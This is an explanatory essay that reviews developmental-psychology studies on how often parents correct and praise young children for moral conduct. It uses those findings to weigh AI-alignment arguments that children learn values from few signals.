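# How much moral feedback children receive while growing up

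## The claim that children learn values from few signals

Moral feedback is a response that shows a child that something they did was right or wrong towards others. A father gives it when he says "that hurt her" after his child slaps a girl, and a teacher gives it when she thanks a pupil for sharing. Psychologists have long asked how much such feedback contributes to an adult's conscience, alongside stories, explanations and the example of other people, and some have observed homes and classrooms to count how often children receive it. The question now also interests researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, because they often use children as their example of a learner that picks up values successfully.

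People who cite the example of children tend to assume that children receive little moral feedback. On this view, parents correct a child only now and then and cannot see the child's thoughts, yet most children grow up decent. If so little teaching is enough, values may be easy to teach. They may also extend easily to new situations, since a few corrections cover only a small part of what a person will meet in life and the child must have generalized to the rest. An AI developer, who controls training far more closely than any parent controls a childhood, could then hope to do at least as well.

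### Who argues from children

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, two AI researchers, make a version of this case in their essay *AI is easy to control*. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works from neuroscience, quotes the passage in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Pope and Belrose write that parents have only "crude and error-prone tools": role models to imitate, and rewards and punishments that suit a child's evolved drives. They call it "striking how well these black box alignment methods work" (a black box is a system whose insides nobody can inspect or adjust). Developers can read and alter every number inside an AI model, so they should be in a better position than parents. Pope and Belrose grant that the results in humans are patchy, that plenty of people are selfish when they can get away with it, and that children sometimes rebel by doing the opposite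 of what they are told. They don't estimate in the passage how much children are rewarded and punished.

Beren Millidge, who also writes about AI and the brain, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Millidge argues that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, since young children know what they want, and notice when things go wrong, well before they can do much about it. This is decent evidence about children's wants but weaker evidence about their morals, because a toddler can know that he wants another child's toy without knowing that it's wrong to take it.

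Millidge's argument does not depend on the signals being few, either. Millidge says in the same essay that data on values are ample because people talk about values all the time. An earlier essay, *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), describes human values as mainly linguistic concepts that people acquire by unsupervised learning, meaning that they learn from language without anyone telling them which answers are right. Reward and copying what others do and approve of then help to tie those concepts to behaviour. On this account, a child could receive very few corrections and still get a lot of moral information.

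Other people also look to upbringing as a model for AI alignment without claiming that children learn values from few signals. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik has proposed that AI researchers look to parents, grandparents, baby-sitters and preschool teachers for help with alignment. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) criticise developers for trying to instil values only after a model's core abilities are in place, and want values built in from the start.

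Others have doubted for years that values generalize easily. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls it a central difficulty that "capabilities generalizes better than alignment": an AI's skills may carry over to new circumstances when its good conduct does not. *Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well* argues that neural networks' preference for simple solutions helps "acting smart" spread beyond the training data, but does much less for "acting aligned with human values". *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* objects that people who find values easy to learn are confusing knowing what humans want with caring about it, and that nobody ever disputed that an AI could work out what humans want. Children show the same gap between knowing and caring when they can recite the rule about hitting and hit anyway.

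Some direct evidence from AI, though early and narrow, is discouraging for the optimists. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared a model given extra training on documents that showed aligned behaviour with a version trained on documents that showed misaligned behaviour. The two versions differed on tests close to the training documents, but not on more realistic tests in which the model chatted or carried out tasks. OpenAI presents this as a negative result for one model and still thinks other varieties of the method might do better.

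### Three claims inside the premise

The argument from children depends on three assumptions: children receive few moral signals, they learn their values from those signals, and they start with little of their own. Anyone who accepts all three must also think that human values are simple, because a nearly blank learner cannot learn something complicated from a few hints. If any of the assumptions is false, the conclusion is weaker. Children may get far more instruction than their parents notice giving. They may learn values from talk and example, with corrections playing only a minor part. Or they may be born with most of what they need, in which case a good outcome in children is poor evidence about a learner with a different starting point.

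Checking whether the signals are few requires recording families and classrooms, counting the corrections and approvals, and extrapolating to a whole childhood. How long the count should run depends on when the learning happens. According to *The Development of Values in Middle Childhood*, children already have a "meaningful understanding of values" at age 5. The paper also proposes signs that values are maturing, including that they become more coherent and more abstract after that age. A total up to the fifth birthday would therefore cover the feedback children receive before they show this early understanding, but only a total up to adulthood would include feedback that may contribute to the later changes.

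Even a careful count from recordings could miss most of the moral feedback a child gets, because the child's own brain may generate much of it. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes proposes that people have an innate "Approval Reward", which makes a person feel good when someone paying attention to them seems pleased, and bad when that someone seems displeased. It then spreads to cases where the other person is absent and the child only imagines what they would think. Byrnes guesses that it fires "thousands of times a day", including when nobody is around. The guess rests on a hypothesized circuit in the hypothalamus and on everyday observation, not on measurement. If the hypothesis is right, a single frown from a parent could lead to many more signals from the child's own brain.

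Byrnes thinks Pope and Belrose have mixed up two explanations of how children acquire values. In one, humans have evolved drives that make them want to fit in and imitate people they admire. In the other, parents and society shape children into kind adults by rewarding and punishing them. Byrnes leans towards the evolved drives, and finds it nearly as absurd to credit parents when their children grow up kind as to credit them when their children grow up with four-chambered hearts. Starvation, isolation or lead poisoning can ruin any child, but within the ordinary range of childhoods Byrnes gives the credit to evolution.

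Counting corrections cannot settle that dispute, because a correlation between correction and conduct could have several explanations. Parents may correct a child often because the child is difficult, and they pass on genes as well as rules. Experiments that vary the feedback would be better evidence, and so would studies of twins and adopted children. Societies where adults rarely teach children right and wrong offer another test. If their children turn out about as decent as children elsewhere, explicit correction cannot be the main reason children become decent.

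Long before language models existed, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, objected to the part of the premise about what the learner brings. His *Detached Lever Fallacy* argues against the proposal to give an AI kindly parents and a good upbringing. The title comes from a science-fiction story in which a captain pries a control lever off an alien ship and expects it to work on his own ship. Upbringing is like that lever, he argues, because it depends on machinery that children inherit. People notice upbringing, which varies between families, but not the inherited machinery that every human child has.

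Yudkowsky supports this with a point from evolutionary biology. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has a thick coat, because it must also sense the cold and link that sense to fur growth. Kindness in response to kind parents is conditional in the same way, so it takes more built-in structure than unconditional kindness would. Children also do more than copy what they get. Those who grow up amid a jumble of half-languages come to speak a creole, a full language with a grammar that the jumble lacked.

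Part of this argument is out of date. Yudkowsky imagined that programmers would have to write an AI's social responses line by line, whereas today's models learn theirs from human text, and Byrnes accepts that language models show some approval-seeking behaviour for that reason. But the objection to the inference still holds. If a few words from a parent work by triggering inherited mechanisms, the small number of words doesn't show how many a learner without those mechanisms would need.

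Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay on Byrnes's work, presents a more recent version that divides the brain into a subsystem that learns over a lifetime and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem that sets the goals and rewards. Byrnes does not think the steering subsystem would be enough by itself. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, from July 2026, Byrnes warns that human social instincts have always worked together with "growing up in a human body, in a human culture, at human speed", and that the same drives might produce different behaviour in an AI. In the same post, Byrnes writes both sides of an argument between an optimist and a pessimist over whether decent people need an occasional real experience of approval, or of getting caught, to stay decent. If they do, even rare feedback would matter, including after childhood.

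Researchers could study what children themselves contribute by looking at what infants do before anyone has corrected them, how similar children's judgments are across very different societies, and cases where children judge correctly without having had the information to learn how. Some philosophers and psychologists think these last cases point to a moral grammar, a set of inborn principles for judging acts.

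### Moral feedback, moral input and four kinds of rule

Moral input is everything from which a child could learn about right and wrong. It includes moral feedback, explanations, stories and the observed conduct of other people. A child who hears a neighbour praised for returning a lost wallet gets moral input but no feedback, because the praise was for somebody else's act. A child can receive much more input than feedback, so the premise that children receive few signals is far more plausible for feedback than for input.

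Much of what parents forbid has little to do with morality. Developmental psychologists commonly sort everyday rules by the reason behind them:

- Moral rules concern harm and fairness to others. A boy must not hit his sister, because it hurts her.
- Conventional rules concern custom. Eating with the hands is bad manners at one family's table and good manners at another's.
- Prudential rules protect the child's own safety. A girl who climbs a bookcase may pull it down on herself.
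- Pragmatic rules prevent mess and inconvenience, and a child who spills milk has broken one of these.

Parents can give the same sharp "No!" to a moral offense, a spill or a dangerous climb, so counting every "No!" in a home will overstate how much moral feedback the child receives, perhaps badly. Whether an act is a moral matter also depends on the circumstances. Spilling milk is a pragmatic matter unless the child pours it over his brother on purpose, and climbing a bookcase becomes a moral matter if a baby is asleep underneath.

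### One scene, several counts

Suppose a three-year-old boy pulls a toy truck out of his little sister's hands and hits her when she grabs for it. Their father says "No," then "We don't hit," and then "Look, she's crying, that hurt her." He tells the boy to give the truck back. The boy throws it on the floor instead, and the father says "And don't throw it, you'll scratch the floor." When the boy finally picks up the truck and hands it over, his father says "Thank you, that was kind."

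An observer who counts episodes would record one signal in this scene. The father responded to four acts (taking, hitting, throwing and giving back), but he treated the throwing as a pragmatic matter, so an observer who counts acts would record three. An observer who counts utterances would record five, because five of the father's six utterances were moral feedback. If the family had one such scene a day, the yearly total would be 365, 1,095 or 1,825 signals, depending only on what the observer counted.

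A strict coder might leave out the order to give the truck back, because it is an instruction about what to do next and only implies that the boy did wrong. The bare "No" could refer to the taking or to the hitting. The sister's crying arguably counts as feedback too, since she is responding to what he did and he can learn something from it, but a count limited to adults' speech will miss it. A count of corrections alone would leave out the thanks. Most of the scene is moral input for the sister but not feedback, because her father was talking about her brother's acts.

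### How AI systems get their training signals

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict a very large body of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Much of the text comes from the internet, and nobody has to mark it as right or wrong. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk on the mathematics of learning, stresses that the same network trained on different data becomes a completely different model.

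A preference comparison is a record that a person or a model judged one AI answer better than another. Typically, the AI produces several answers to one request and a human judge picks the most suitable one. The record does not have to include the reason for the choice.

A scalar reward is a single number given as feedback, with no reason attached. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many preference comparisons to train one model to score any new answer. They then adjust another model to produce answers that score higher.

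A scalar reward can't convey the father's "that hurt her" except as a low number. The closest equivalent is in pretraining text, which includes many sentences about people who get hurt and why. So a child's moral feedback is most like preference comparisons and rewards, while the rest of the child's moral input is more like pretraining text. Byrnes holds that most of a language model's inclinations come from pretraining, and titled a July 2026 post *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. Byrnes also points out a difference that counting signals can't capture. A freshly pretrained model imitates human text automatically, because predicting that text is all it learned to do, whereas a child imitates people when he wants to and can watch a lot of sharing without starting to share.

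## How often parents correct young children

Parents' corrections are the best-documented part of the moral feedback children receive, at least up to the third birthday. Researchers have filmed toddlers at home, noted each time a parent stepped in, and worked out why. They found that parents step in every few minutes, usually because of a mess, an inconvenience or a possible fall, and seldom because the child has wronged somebody.

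### Counts from home visits

The clearest figures come from *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* (Dahl, 2016). An observer visited 26 families in the western United States for two and a half hours when their infant was 14 months old, and visited most of them again at 19 and 24 months. The mothers were told to carry on as if nobody were watching. The observer filmed the child from a distance and logged every transgression situation, meaning an episode in which the mother tried to stop what the child was doing or told the child it was bad.

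The 72 visits totalled 180 hours and produced 1,861 of these situations, or 10.3 an hour. The mother was worried about mess or inconvenience in 1,042 of them (56%) and about the child's own safety in 699 (37.6%). Only 120 (6.4%) were about harm to others, such as hitting, biting or kicking, so mothers corrected their child for hurting someone about once every hour and a half. The victims were siblings in 43% of these cases, parents in 40% and pets in 17%.

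Dahl defines moral offenses narrowly. Another 6% of situations didn't fit the three types, and Dahl left them out of the total. Half of those were disputes over property. A toddler who takes his sister's toy is treating her unfairly even if he doesn't hurt her, so some of these disputes belong with the moral corrections. Adding all the property disputes would bring the moral rate to about one an hour and the moral share to 9%.

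The rate also varies widely between children. If moral corrections came at random and at the same rate for every child, fewer than one child in a hundred would receive none in 7.5 hours. In fact, 3 of the 22 children who had all three visits received none. This is partly because fights come in bursts, but some toddlers probably also hit much more than others, or have mothers who leave more hitting uncorrected.

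*Raising Toddlers* (Isarowong, 2016) counted every message through which families tried to teach or steer a young child. It used videos from a Chicago project that began filming in 1982 and followed African American children in poor neighborhoods from birth. Isarowong transcribed one hour of video at 12, 24 and 36 months for each of the 17 children who had usable video at all three ages. The 51 hours contained 1,895 messages, about 37 an hour. Of these, 114 (6.0%), or about 2.2 an hour, concerned the safety or fair treatment of other people.

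The totals differ almost fourfold, but the moral share is practically the same. The totals differ mainly because Isarowong didn't require the child to be doing anything wrong. Isarowong would count it as a message if a mother fixed her daughter's shoe or told her to say hello, but Dahl's observers would have had no reason to log either. Isarowong also chose hours when the child was interacting with somebody, and counted messages from any adult in the home, while Dahl counted only the mother's interventions.

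The matching 6% is less reassuring than it looks, because it is 6% of different things. Nearly all of Isarowong's extra messages are about manners, meals, chores, washing and dressing, and the child's own preferences, and these swell the total without adding anything moral. Isarowong's finer categories allow a closer comparison:

| What the correction or message was about | Dahl, per hour | Isarowong, per hour |
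|---|---|---|
| Harm to others (Isarowong also includes fairness) | 0.67 | 2.2 |
| The child's own safety | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Mess and inconvenience (for Isarowong, protecting property) | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Everything else | about 0.7 | 26 |

The two groups of families are nearly identical on safety and close on mess and property. If we count only the first three rows, Isarowong's total would be about 11 an hour, much like Dahl's, but the moral share would be 20%. The agreement on 6% is therefore partly coincidence, and the moral rates differ by a factor of three.

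Some of that gap comes from definitions. Isarowong's moral category counts encouragement as well as objections, and it covers sharing, taking turns and not making fun of people. The rest could come from the choice of hours, the other adults in the room, the older children in the sample, or chance. At each age, 5 or 6 of Isarowong's 17 hours had no moral message, so a few households with many messages could have raised the average a lot.

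Dahl's sorting of situations is also more reliable than Isarowong's. Two independent coders agreed very well on which kind of rule the child had broken (a score of 0.90, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Isarowong relied on one coder and didn't test whether a second would have coded the videos the same way. Still, the two studies found broadly similar rates of moral correction for toddlers, between once every 90 minutes and a little over twice an hour.

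These are counts of episodes, and counts of single acts would be much higher. In one of Isarowong's examples, a toddler wanders off and her mother calls her back, explains that there's nothing there, calls again and leads her away by the hand. Isarowong counts this as one message made up of eight acts of parenting. The mothers in Dahl's study took from 1 to 27 actions in a single situation.

### Prohibitions, commands and the 400 "no"s

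Hart and Risley report in *The early catastrophe* that children of professional parents heard about 5 prohibitions an hour, children in working-class families 7, and children in families on welfare 11. They recorded 42 American children for an hour a month, from before the children could talk until they turned three, for a total of more than 1,300 hours.

Hart and Risley do not divide the prohibitions by subject. If Dahl's 6.4% applied to them too, the children would have heard between 0.3 and 0.7 moral prohibitions an hour, but this is a guess. A family that says "no" twice as often may not be giving more moral feedback, because the extra prohibitions may be about other things, such as touching the stove.

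The figure for welfare families is also uncertain because it comes from only six households. All six were African American, whereas only one of the 13 professional families was, so the comparison can't separate the effect of income from the effects of other differences between the groups. The welfare figure could reflect poverty, the habits of those six families, or their unease at having a researcher in their home.

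Most later criticism of Hart and Risley concerns their best-known claim, that poor children hear some 30 million fewer words than rich ones by about age four. Douglas Sperry, Linda Sperry and Peggy Miller (2019) looked at children in five American communities and did not find the gap. They found large differences between families of the same class, and argued that researchers undercount the words in poorer homes when they leave out secondary caregivers and talk the child overhears. This criticism doesn't directly address the counts of prohibitions, but those may also be too low, because a researcher who leaves out a grandmother's words also leaves out her "no"s.

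An older study supports the idea that class makes a difference. Minton, Kagan and Levine (1971), in *Maternal Control and Obedience in the Two-Year-Old*, observed 90 firstborn children at home, twice each, at 27 months. Mothers who had not been to college were "markedly more prohibitive and intrusive" than mothers who had. All the children were white, so race cannot explain the result. However, Minton and colleagues concentrated on what they called material standards and mostly saw mothers forbidding mild misdemeanors, so their result is weak evidence that less educated mothers give more moral correction.

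Commands are much more frequent than prohibitions. For *An Observational Study of Mothers' Commands and Their Young Children's Responses*, Bailey visited 15 mothers and their firstborn children, aged about 14 months, six times for 40 minutes each. The mothers gave an average of 30 commands an hour. Most of these told the child to do something rather than not to do something, and a command like "come here" is a correction only if the child has gone somewhere forbidden.

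A popular claim is that toddlers hear "no" 400 times a day. Over the 14-hour waking day that Hart and Risley assume, that would be 29 times an hour, which is more than two and a half times the rate of prohibitions in their welfare families and almost six times the rate in their professional families. It is very close to Bailey's rate for commands of every kind, so the claim would be believable if every "come here" and "give it to Mommy" counted as a "no". But it is far above any rate of refusals and reprimands in these studies, and it is even less plausible as a count of moral feedback.

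### Every six to nine minutes

Hoffman (2000), in *From Discipline to Internalization*, argues that guilt and the inner motive to treat others well begin in discipline encounters, especially those in which the child has harmed someone. In a discipline encounter, a parent tries to change a child's behavior against the child's will. Hoffman admits that parents also influence children through affection, play, explanation and example, but singles out discipline partly because it is so frequent.

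People who make this argument usually cite the figure that parents of children aged 2 to 10 try to change the child's behavior every 6 to 9 minutes, or about 50 times a day. That rate is plausible for toddlers, since it equals about 7 to 10 attempts an hour, and the mothers in Dahl's study intervened 10.3 times an hour. The daily total is also plausible if it allows for naps and time apart, because 50 attempts at that rate would span only 5 to 7.5 hours.

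It is harder to believe that parents keep this up until a child is 10, because the home studies with good counts were of toddlers. Minton and colleagues observed only children aged 27 months. Ten-year-olds spend much of the day at school and can usually do everyday tasks more safely, so their parents probably have fewer reasons to correct them.

The figure also isn't a count of moral feedback. At Dahl's share, about 3 of the 50 daily encounters would concern harm to another person. This is a problem for Hoffman's argument from frequency, because the encounters his theory relies on for moral development are a small minority of all discipline encounters. Hoffman could reply that three a day is still plenty, or that a child who learns to take a parent's wishes seriously over spilled milk is readier to listen when the subject is hitting. The second reply is plausible, but these counts don't test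 it.

Hoffman also reports that in his intensive study of preschoolers, published in 1963, the average encounter took two or three attempts, one took 17, and the children eventually complied more than 80% of the time. Dahl's figures for toddlers are lower, but they measure the response to the first attempt. The toddlers stopped at once in 42% to 59% of situations, depending on the kind of rule. After that, mothers relented or compromised in at most about 10% of situations.

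Some researchers count conflicts instead, and their numbers should be lower, because a conflict requires the child to resist. In *A Longitudinal Study of Mother-Child Conflict During the First Two Years*, Lampard (1994) observed mothers and children at 10, 16 and 24 months, and recorded both how often mothers tried to control the child and how many of those attempts led to a conflict. Leaving out every situation in which Dahl's toddlers stopped at once would cut the overall rate from 10.3 an hour to about 5.7. The moral rate would fall from 0.67 an hour to about 0.27, or one conflict over something like hitting every three or four hours.

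### How mothers react when a child hurts someone

A rare correction can still teach a child a lot if it stands out from the others. Corrections for hurting someone also have to come from other people, because a toddler who bites his brother doesn't feel the pain himself, as he would if he touched a hot heater. Dahl expected mothers to be more insistent about harm to others for this reason, and also because mothers think it matters more and because hitting is so hard to prevent. Parents can put a gate on the stairs, but they can't do much to stop a toddler from hitting his sister.

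The mothers were more insistent in moral situations than in those involving safety or inconvenience. In moral situations, 90% of their commands were direct ("don't hit your brother"), compared with 76% for safety and 73% for inconvenience. They relented or compromised in 2.5% of moral situations, 7% of safety situations and 10% of situations about inconvenience. They were also less likely to distract the child in moral situations. If the child got upset, the mothers often softened their response to a mess or a risky climb with comfort or a kind word, but they seldom did so after the child had hurt somebody.

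Dahl's coders rated how badly someone could have been hurt in each situation, on a scale with being hit by a car at the top. The safety situations were more dangerous on average, yet mothers were firmest about the acts that threatened less injury, presumably because the person hurt would be somebody else.

These differences are statistically solid, but a toddler may not be able to learn much from them. Mothers use direct commands most of the time whatever the child is doing, and mess and danger come up far more often than hitting, so firmness alone is a weak sign that a rule is moral. If a child hears a direct command and knows nothing else about the situation, theChance that the matter is a moral one rises from 6.4% to only about 8% on Dahl's figures, assuming that mothers give as many commands in one kind of situation as in another.

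Dahl's trained observers had video recordings, but in 30% to 40% of situations they still had some doubt about why the mother had stepped in, and phoned her afterwards to ask. Some of this doubt arose only because they didn't know the household, for example what was in a cupboard. A young child may know such things, but can't ask for an explanation the way the observers did.

The victim's reaction is probably a better clue. Dahl describes an experiment in which preschoolers watched an unfamiliar action that an adult then prohibited. For some children the action hurt a puppet, and for others it only made a box produce a sound. The children who saw the puppet get hurt judged the action morally wrong, while the others thought it broke a custom or wasn't wrong at all. Since an adult prohibited the action in both cases, the children must have been paying attention to the harm. The reasons mothers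 give are another good clue, since mothers mentioned harm to others in most of the moral situations they explained and almost never in other kinds of situations.

The toddlers in Dahl's study stopped at once in 59% of moral situations, compared with 42% of safety situations and 46% of inconvenience situations. They also protested less over moral corrections than over those about inconvenience. Dahl takes this as a sign that toddlers notice the difference in how strongly their mothers insist, and the result held when the mother used no physical force. A simpler possible explanation is that a child who has just hit someone has less to give up by stopping than a child who is climbing a sofa, because a hit is over in a second.

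### How correction changes with age

Between their children's first and third birthdays, parents steer them about equally often, but about different things. Isarowong counted 633 messages at 12 months, 629 at 24 months and 633 at 36 months. Messages about the child's own safety fell from 109 to 34 as the children became steadier on their feet and learned what to avoid, while messages about keeping order and about manners increased. Moral messages rose from 34 to 36 to 44, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

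As the children grew, the mothers in Dahl's study distracted them less often, in 17% of situations at 14 months but only 7% at 24 months, and used less physical force. The mothers also rated it as more important that the child follow the rules. The children protested verbally in 1% of situations at the first visit and 12% at the last.

The good counts of how often parents correct children end by the third birthday. Dahl's end at 24 months, and Isarowong's and Hart and Risley's end at 36. Moral correction could become rarer after that, because toddlers use less force against others after the second year and older children spend less time under a parent's eye. It could also become more common, because a four-year-old can lie, cheat at a game, break a promise and say something cruel, and a 14-month-old can't. Researchers can't settle this by extending the toddler rates in a straight line.

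*Discipline in context*, a report on 100 New Zealand families, covers children up to the age of five. Its main record of discipline was a diary that parents kept for three days. Diaries can cover times when an observer would be unwelcome, such as bedtime. But a parent who intervenes ten times an hour would have to write about a hundred entries in a ten-hour day, which few parents of small children have time to do. Diaries therefore probably capture the clashes that parents remember but miss brief corrections, such as saying "gentle!" when a child reaches for the cat.

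### How observation distorts the counts

In *A cautionary note*, observers spent seven hours with each of 36 families who had a child aged 18 to 24 months. Parents interacted less in the first two sessions than they did later, and their early interactions were more negative and less positive. Short studies may therefore record too few interactions and too high a proportion of reprimands, even though parents might be expected to behave better in front of a stranger.

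Boys also received many more negative responses in the early sessions. This casts some doubt on another of Minton and colleagues' findings, that mothers were more intrusive with sons than with daughters, because the researchers had seen each family only twice. Dahl found no significant effects of the child's sex.

Isarowong's families had more time to get used to filming. The Chicago project had filmed them every six weeks in the first year, and Isarowong normally skipped the first hour of a session. The camera still sometimes affected what families did. In one scene, a mother notices her toddler staring at it, tells her to say hello, and waves the child's arm for her. Isarowong's coder recorded this as a message about social manners, but it would never have occurred without the filming.

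When the visits took place and who was there matter at least as much. Dahl scheduled every visit to include a meal, which probably raised the count of corrections about mess. Every child also had an older sibling in the house during the visit, and siblings made up 43% of the victims. Without the sibling cases, the moral rate would drop from 0.67 an hour to about 0.38, although an only child might hit his parents more. Dahl points out that the rate could be higher on a playground because there are more children to hit. The families were also not typical of the country. They came from a university's list of research volunteers, and 77% of the parents had a college degree.

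Asking parents avoids the need for an observer in the home, but parents' reports can be very inaccurate. George Holden and colleagues made audio recordings of families at home and captured 41 incidents of spanking or hitting (Medical Xpress, 2014). The rate was higher than in earlier studies that relied on parents' reports, in which parents of two-year-olds typically reported about 18 slaps or spankings a year. The punishment achieved little in the short run, since the child misbehaved again within ten minutes in 30 of the 41 incidents.

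Parents may prefer not to admit hitting a child, so they might report ordinary correction more honestly. But questionnaires can also fail because their highest answer is too low. *Don't touch*, a study of toddlers and their older siblings, asked parents how often they used reprimands such as "don't do that" and other kinds of discipline, on a scale that ended at "several times a day". Such a scale can show which parents are stricter than others, but not how many times a day they correct their children, because at the rate Dahl observed, an ordinary mother would reach the top of it within the first hour of the morning.

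## How often children are praised for good conduct

Hart and Risley heard parents encourage their children 32 times an hour in professional families, 12 times in working-class families and 5 times in families on welfare. Encouragements outnumbered prohibitions in all but the welfare families.

Most of the encouragement Hart and Risley's children heard probably had nothing to do with how they treated anyone. A parent can say "good job" when a child finishes a puzzle, eats a carrot or shares a biscuit, but only the praise for sharing is moral feedback. The interviews in *Parenting with psychosis*, a study of parents with and without psychotic disorders, include both kinds of praise. One parent praises a son when "he's done as he was told", which rewards obedience whatever the instruction was. Another tells a worried child "I'm really proud of you for telling me", which praises honesty. If about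 6% of encouragement were moral, as with corrections, Hart and Risley's children would have heard between 0.3 and 2 moral approvals an hour. That is only a guess, because parents may well praise kindness more readily than they scold cruelty, or less readily.

### Thanks and praise for toddlers who help

Researchers know more about praise for helping than about praise for sharing or honesty. Dahl (2015), in *The Developing Social Context of Infant Helping in Two U.S. Samples*, interviewed 76 mothers and filmed everyday life in 51 families. The families were middle-class and American, with a child between 11 and 25 months old. Most of the children helped at home from around their first birthday, and their families frequently encouraged, thanked or praised them for it. *Into the Wild*, Dahl's essay on studying infants at home, adds that the children received at least one of these responses in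 most situations where they helped.

In *The Context of Early Helping Behavior*, which seems to report an early stage of the same project, Dahl, Schuck and colleagues asked 76 mothers by phone to describe a recent occasion when their child had helped. Of these acts, 66% had drawn some form of praise. They also filmed 12 families for two and a half hours when the child was 14 months old and again at 24 months, and parents praised 63% of the helpful acts. The two figures are close, so a tendency to remember charming occasions doesn't seem to have distorted the mothers' reports much, though 12 families is a small sample.

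Some of this praise may not have been moral feedback. The toddlers were putting toys away, wiping surfaces and watering plants. A mother who thanks her son for putting his blocks in the box may be approving of his kindness, his tidiness or his obedience, and he may not be able to tell which. Parents had asked for 51% of the helpful acts in the films and were more likely to praise those than unprompted ones, so fewer than a third of all the acts were both unprompted and praised.

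These families are roughly comparable to those in which Dahl counted corrections. Both projects used visits of the same length and planned to include 26 families, so they probably share many households. Mothers in Dahl's count corrected their toddler for harming someone 0.67 times an hour. At a praise rate of 63%, a toddler who helped slightly more than once an hour would have received as much praise for helping as correction for harming. Not every toddler helps that often, since 2 of the 12 filmed children went through at least one whole visit without helping.

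Praise may also become rarer as children grow. In the interviews, mothers of older toddlers were less likely to report praising them. Dahl and colleagues suggest that these mothers may have come to expect the help. The films showed no such decline, but parents corrected or extended the child's efforts more often at 24 months. Parents who praise good conduct less because they expect it may still approve of it just as much.

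In *Happily Unhelpful*, Hammond and Brownell (2018) asked 528 American parents of children aged 1 to 4, in an online survey, why their child wanted to join in with chores. Parents could choose several reasons from a list, and overall they chose praise most often, ahead of fun and time with the parent. Parents of 4-year-olds, however, chose time with the parent most often.

About three quarters of the parents also said the child's help was sometimes unhelpful. One described telling a son what a good job he was doing, then redoing the work when he wasn't looking. This is kind and probably sensible, but it means toddlers can get the same praise whether they make a job easier or harder.

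### Whether praise makes children kinder

Children who get more praise for kindness are not reliably kinder. Warneken and Tomasello (2013), in *Parental Presence and Encouragement Do Not Influence Helping in Young Children*, describe two observational studies that suggest, if anything, that they are less kind. Nancy Eisenberg and colleagues (1992) watched children at home at 19 to 27 months old. The more often parents rewarded a child for helping or sharing on request, the less the child did for other children two years later. Joan Grusec (1991) found a similar trend among 4-year-olds. Those whose parents gave less acknowledgement, approval and praise for kind acts tended to be kinder overall.

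Neither result shows that praise does harm. Parents may try hardest to praise the children who seldom help, and those children may still be less helpful two years later whatever their parents did. The evidence on younger children is more favourable to praise. *Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system*, a 2024 review, reports that encouragement and praise early in the second year of life are linked to helping both then and later.

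Experiments can test whether encouragement leads children to help, rather than the reverse. Science News' *How to help your toddler be helpful (with caveats)* describes one, led by Dahl, in which researchers encouraged some infants to help a person who had dropped something and did not encourage others. Among the younger infants, those who were encouraged helped twice as often, and they continued to help more in several later trials without encouragement. Encouragement did not affect infants between 15 and 18 months.

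Warneken and Tomasello's 2013 results fit that pattern. They gave 24-month-olds the chance to hand dropped objects to a stranger. In one experiment with 36 children, a parent urged the child to help, sat by silently, or left the room. The three groups helped about equally often. They also did so in a later round with no parent in the room, when helping meant leaving a ball pool or a toy tractor. In a second experiment, ordering the child to help made no difference either. But the researchers kept only children who had already helped five times, so encouragement had little room to increase helping. Encouragement may get 1-year-olds to start helping and matter much less after that.

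Praise has mixed effects on older children. Warneken and Tomasello report that in an experiment by Grusec and Redler (1980), praise made 5- and 7-year-olds donate more on the spot, but not in a different task or on later occasions. Praise had a lasting effect only on 8- to 10-year-olds, and only when the adult praised the child's character and not just the act. In another experiment, adults trained 4- and 5-year-olds to share and praised them for it. The children shared more when the trainer was in the room, but went back to their earlier behavior when the trainer left. They seem to have learned what that adult liked rather than learned to be generous.

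### Toddlers who helped less after a reward

The best-known experiment on this subject, reported in Warneken and Tomasello's *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008), tested a toy as a reward. An adult at a desk dropped things such as pens and paper balls and reached for them without success. The researchers had randomly assigned each child to one of three groups, which determined how the adult responded if the child handed an object back. In the reward group, the adult said "For this, you get a cube" and gave the child a cube that set off a jingling machine. In the praise group, the adult said the child's name and "that's really nice!" In the neutral group, the adult took the object and carried on working without a word.

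The rewards and praise stopped after a child had helped five times. The child then had nine more chances to help, which usually meant leaving a toy instrument that lit up and played tunes. Children who had received no response helped 89% of the time, those who had been praised 81%, and those who had been rewarded with cubes 53%.

Two of the 12 rewarded children stopped helping altogether, but they don't account for the whole drop, since the other ten helped only about 64% of the time. The cubes hadn't made children quicker to help even while the children were still getting them, as all three groups needed about six chances to help five times.

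Warneken and Tomasello interpret this as overjustification, in which a person rewarded for something they already like doing comes to see it as a means to the reward and loses interest when the reward stops. Disappointment could also explain the result. A toddler who has earned five cubes and then gets none might sulk, or think the game is over, without caring any less about the adult. The experiment lasted a single session, so it can't show whether the effect would have worn off by the next day.

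The sample was also small and selective. Each group had 12 children, too few to detect a modest effect of praise in either direction, and another 18 children dropped out because they clung to a parent, never helped, or helped fewer than five times. Warneken and Tomasello accept that rewards might benefit children with very little inclination to help, and that children too shy to help on their own might need encouragement.

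Later work supports the effect, with some complications. Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016), in *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, gave 96 children the chance to even out an unfair division by giving up some of their own share. Children who had earlier been rewarded for sharing equally were less willing to do so than children who had received praise or no response. This extends the finding to acts that require a sacrifice, although Tomasello worked on both studies. *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas* (2024), a replication of the helping experiment with 4-year-olds, reports that none of the rewarded children stopped helping. This is a weak test of the effect, because most of the rewarded toddlers in the original experiment also kept helping, but less often.

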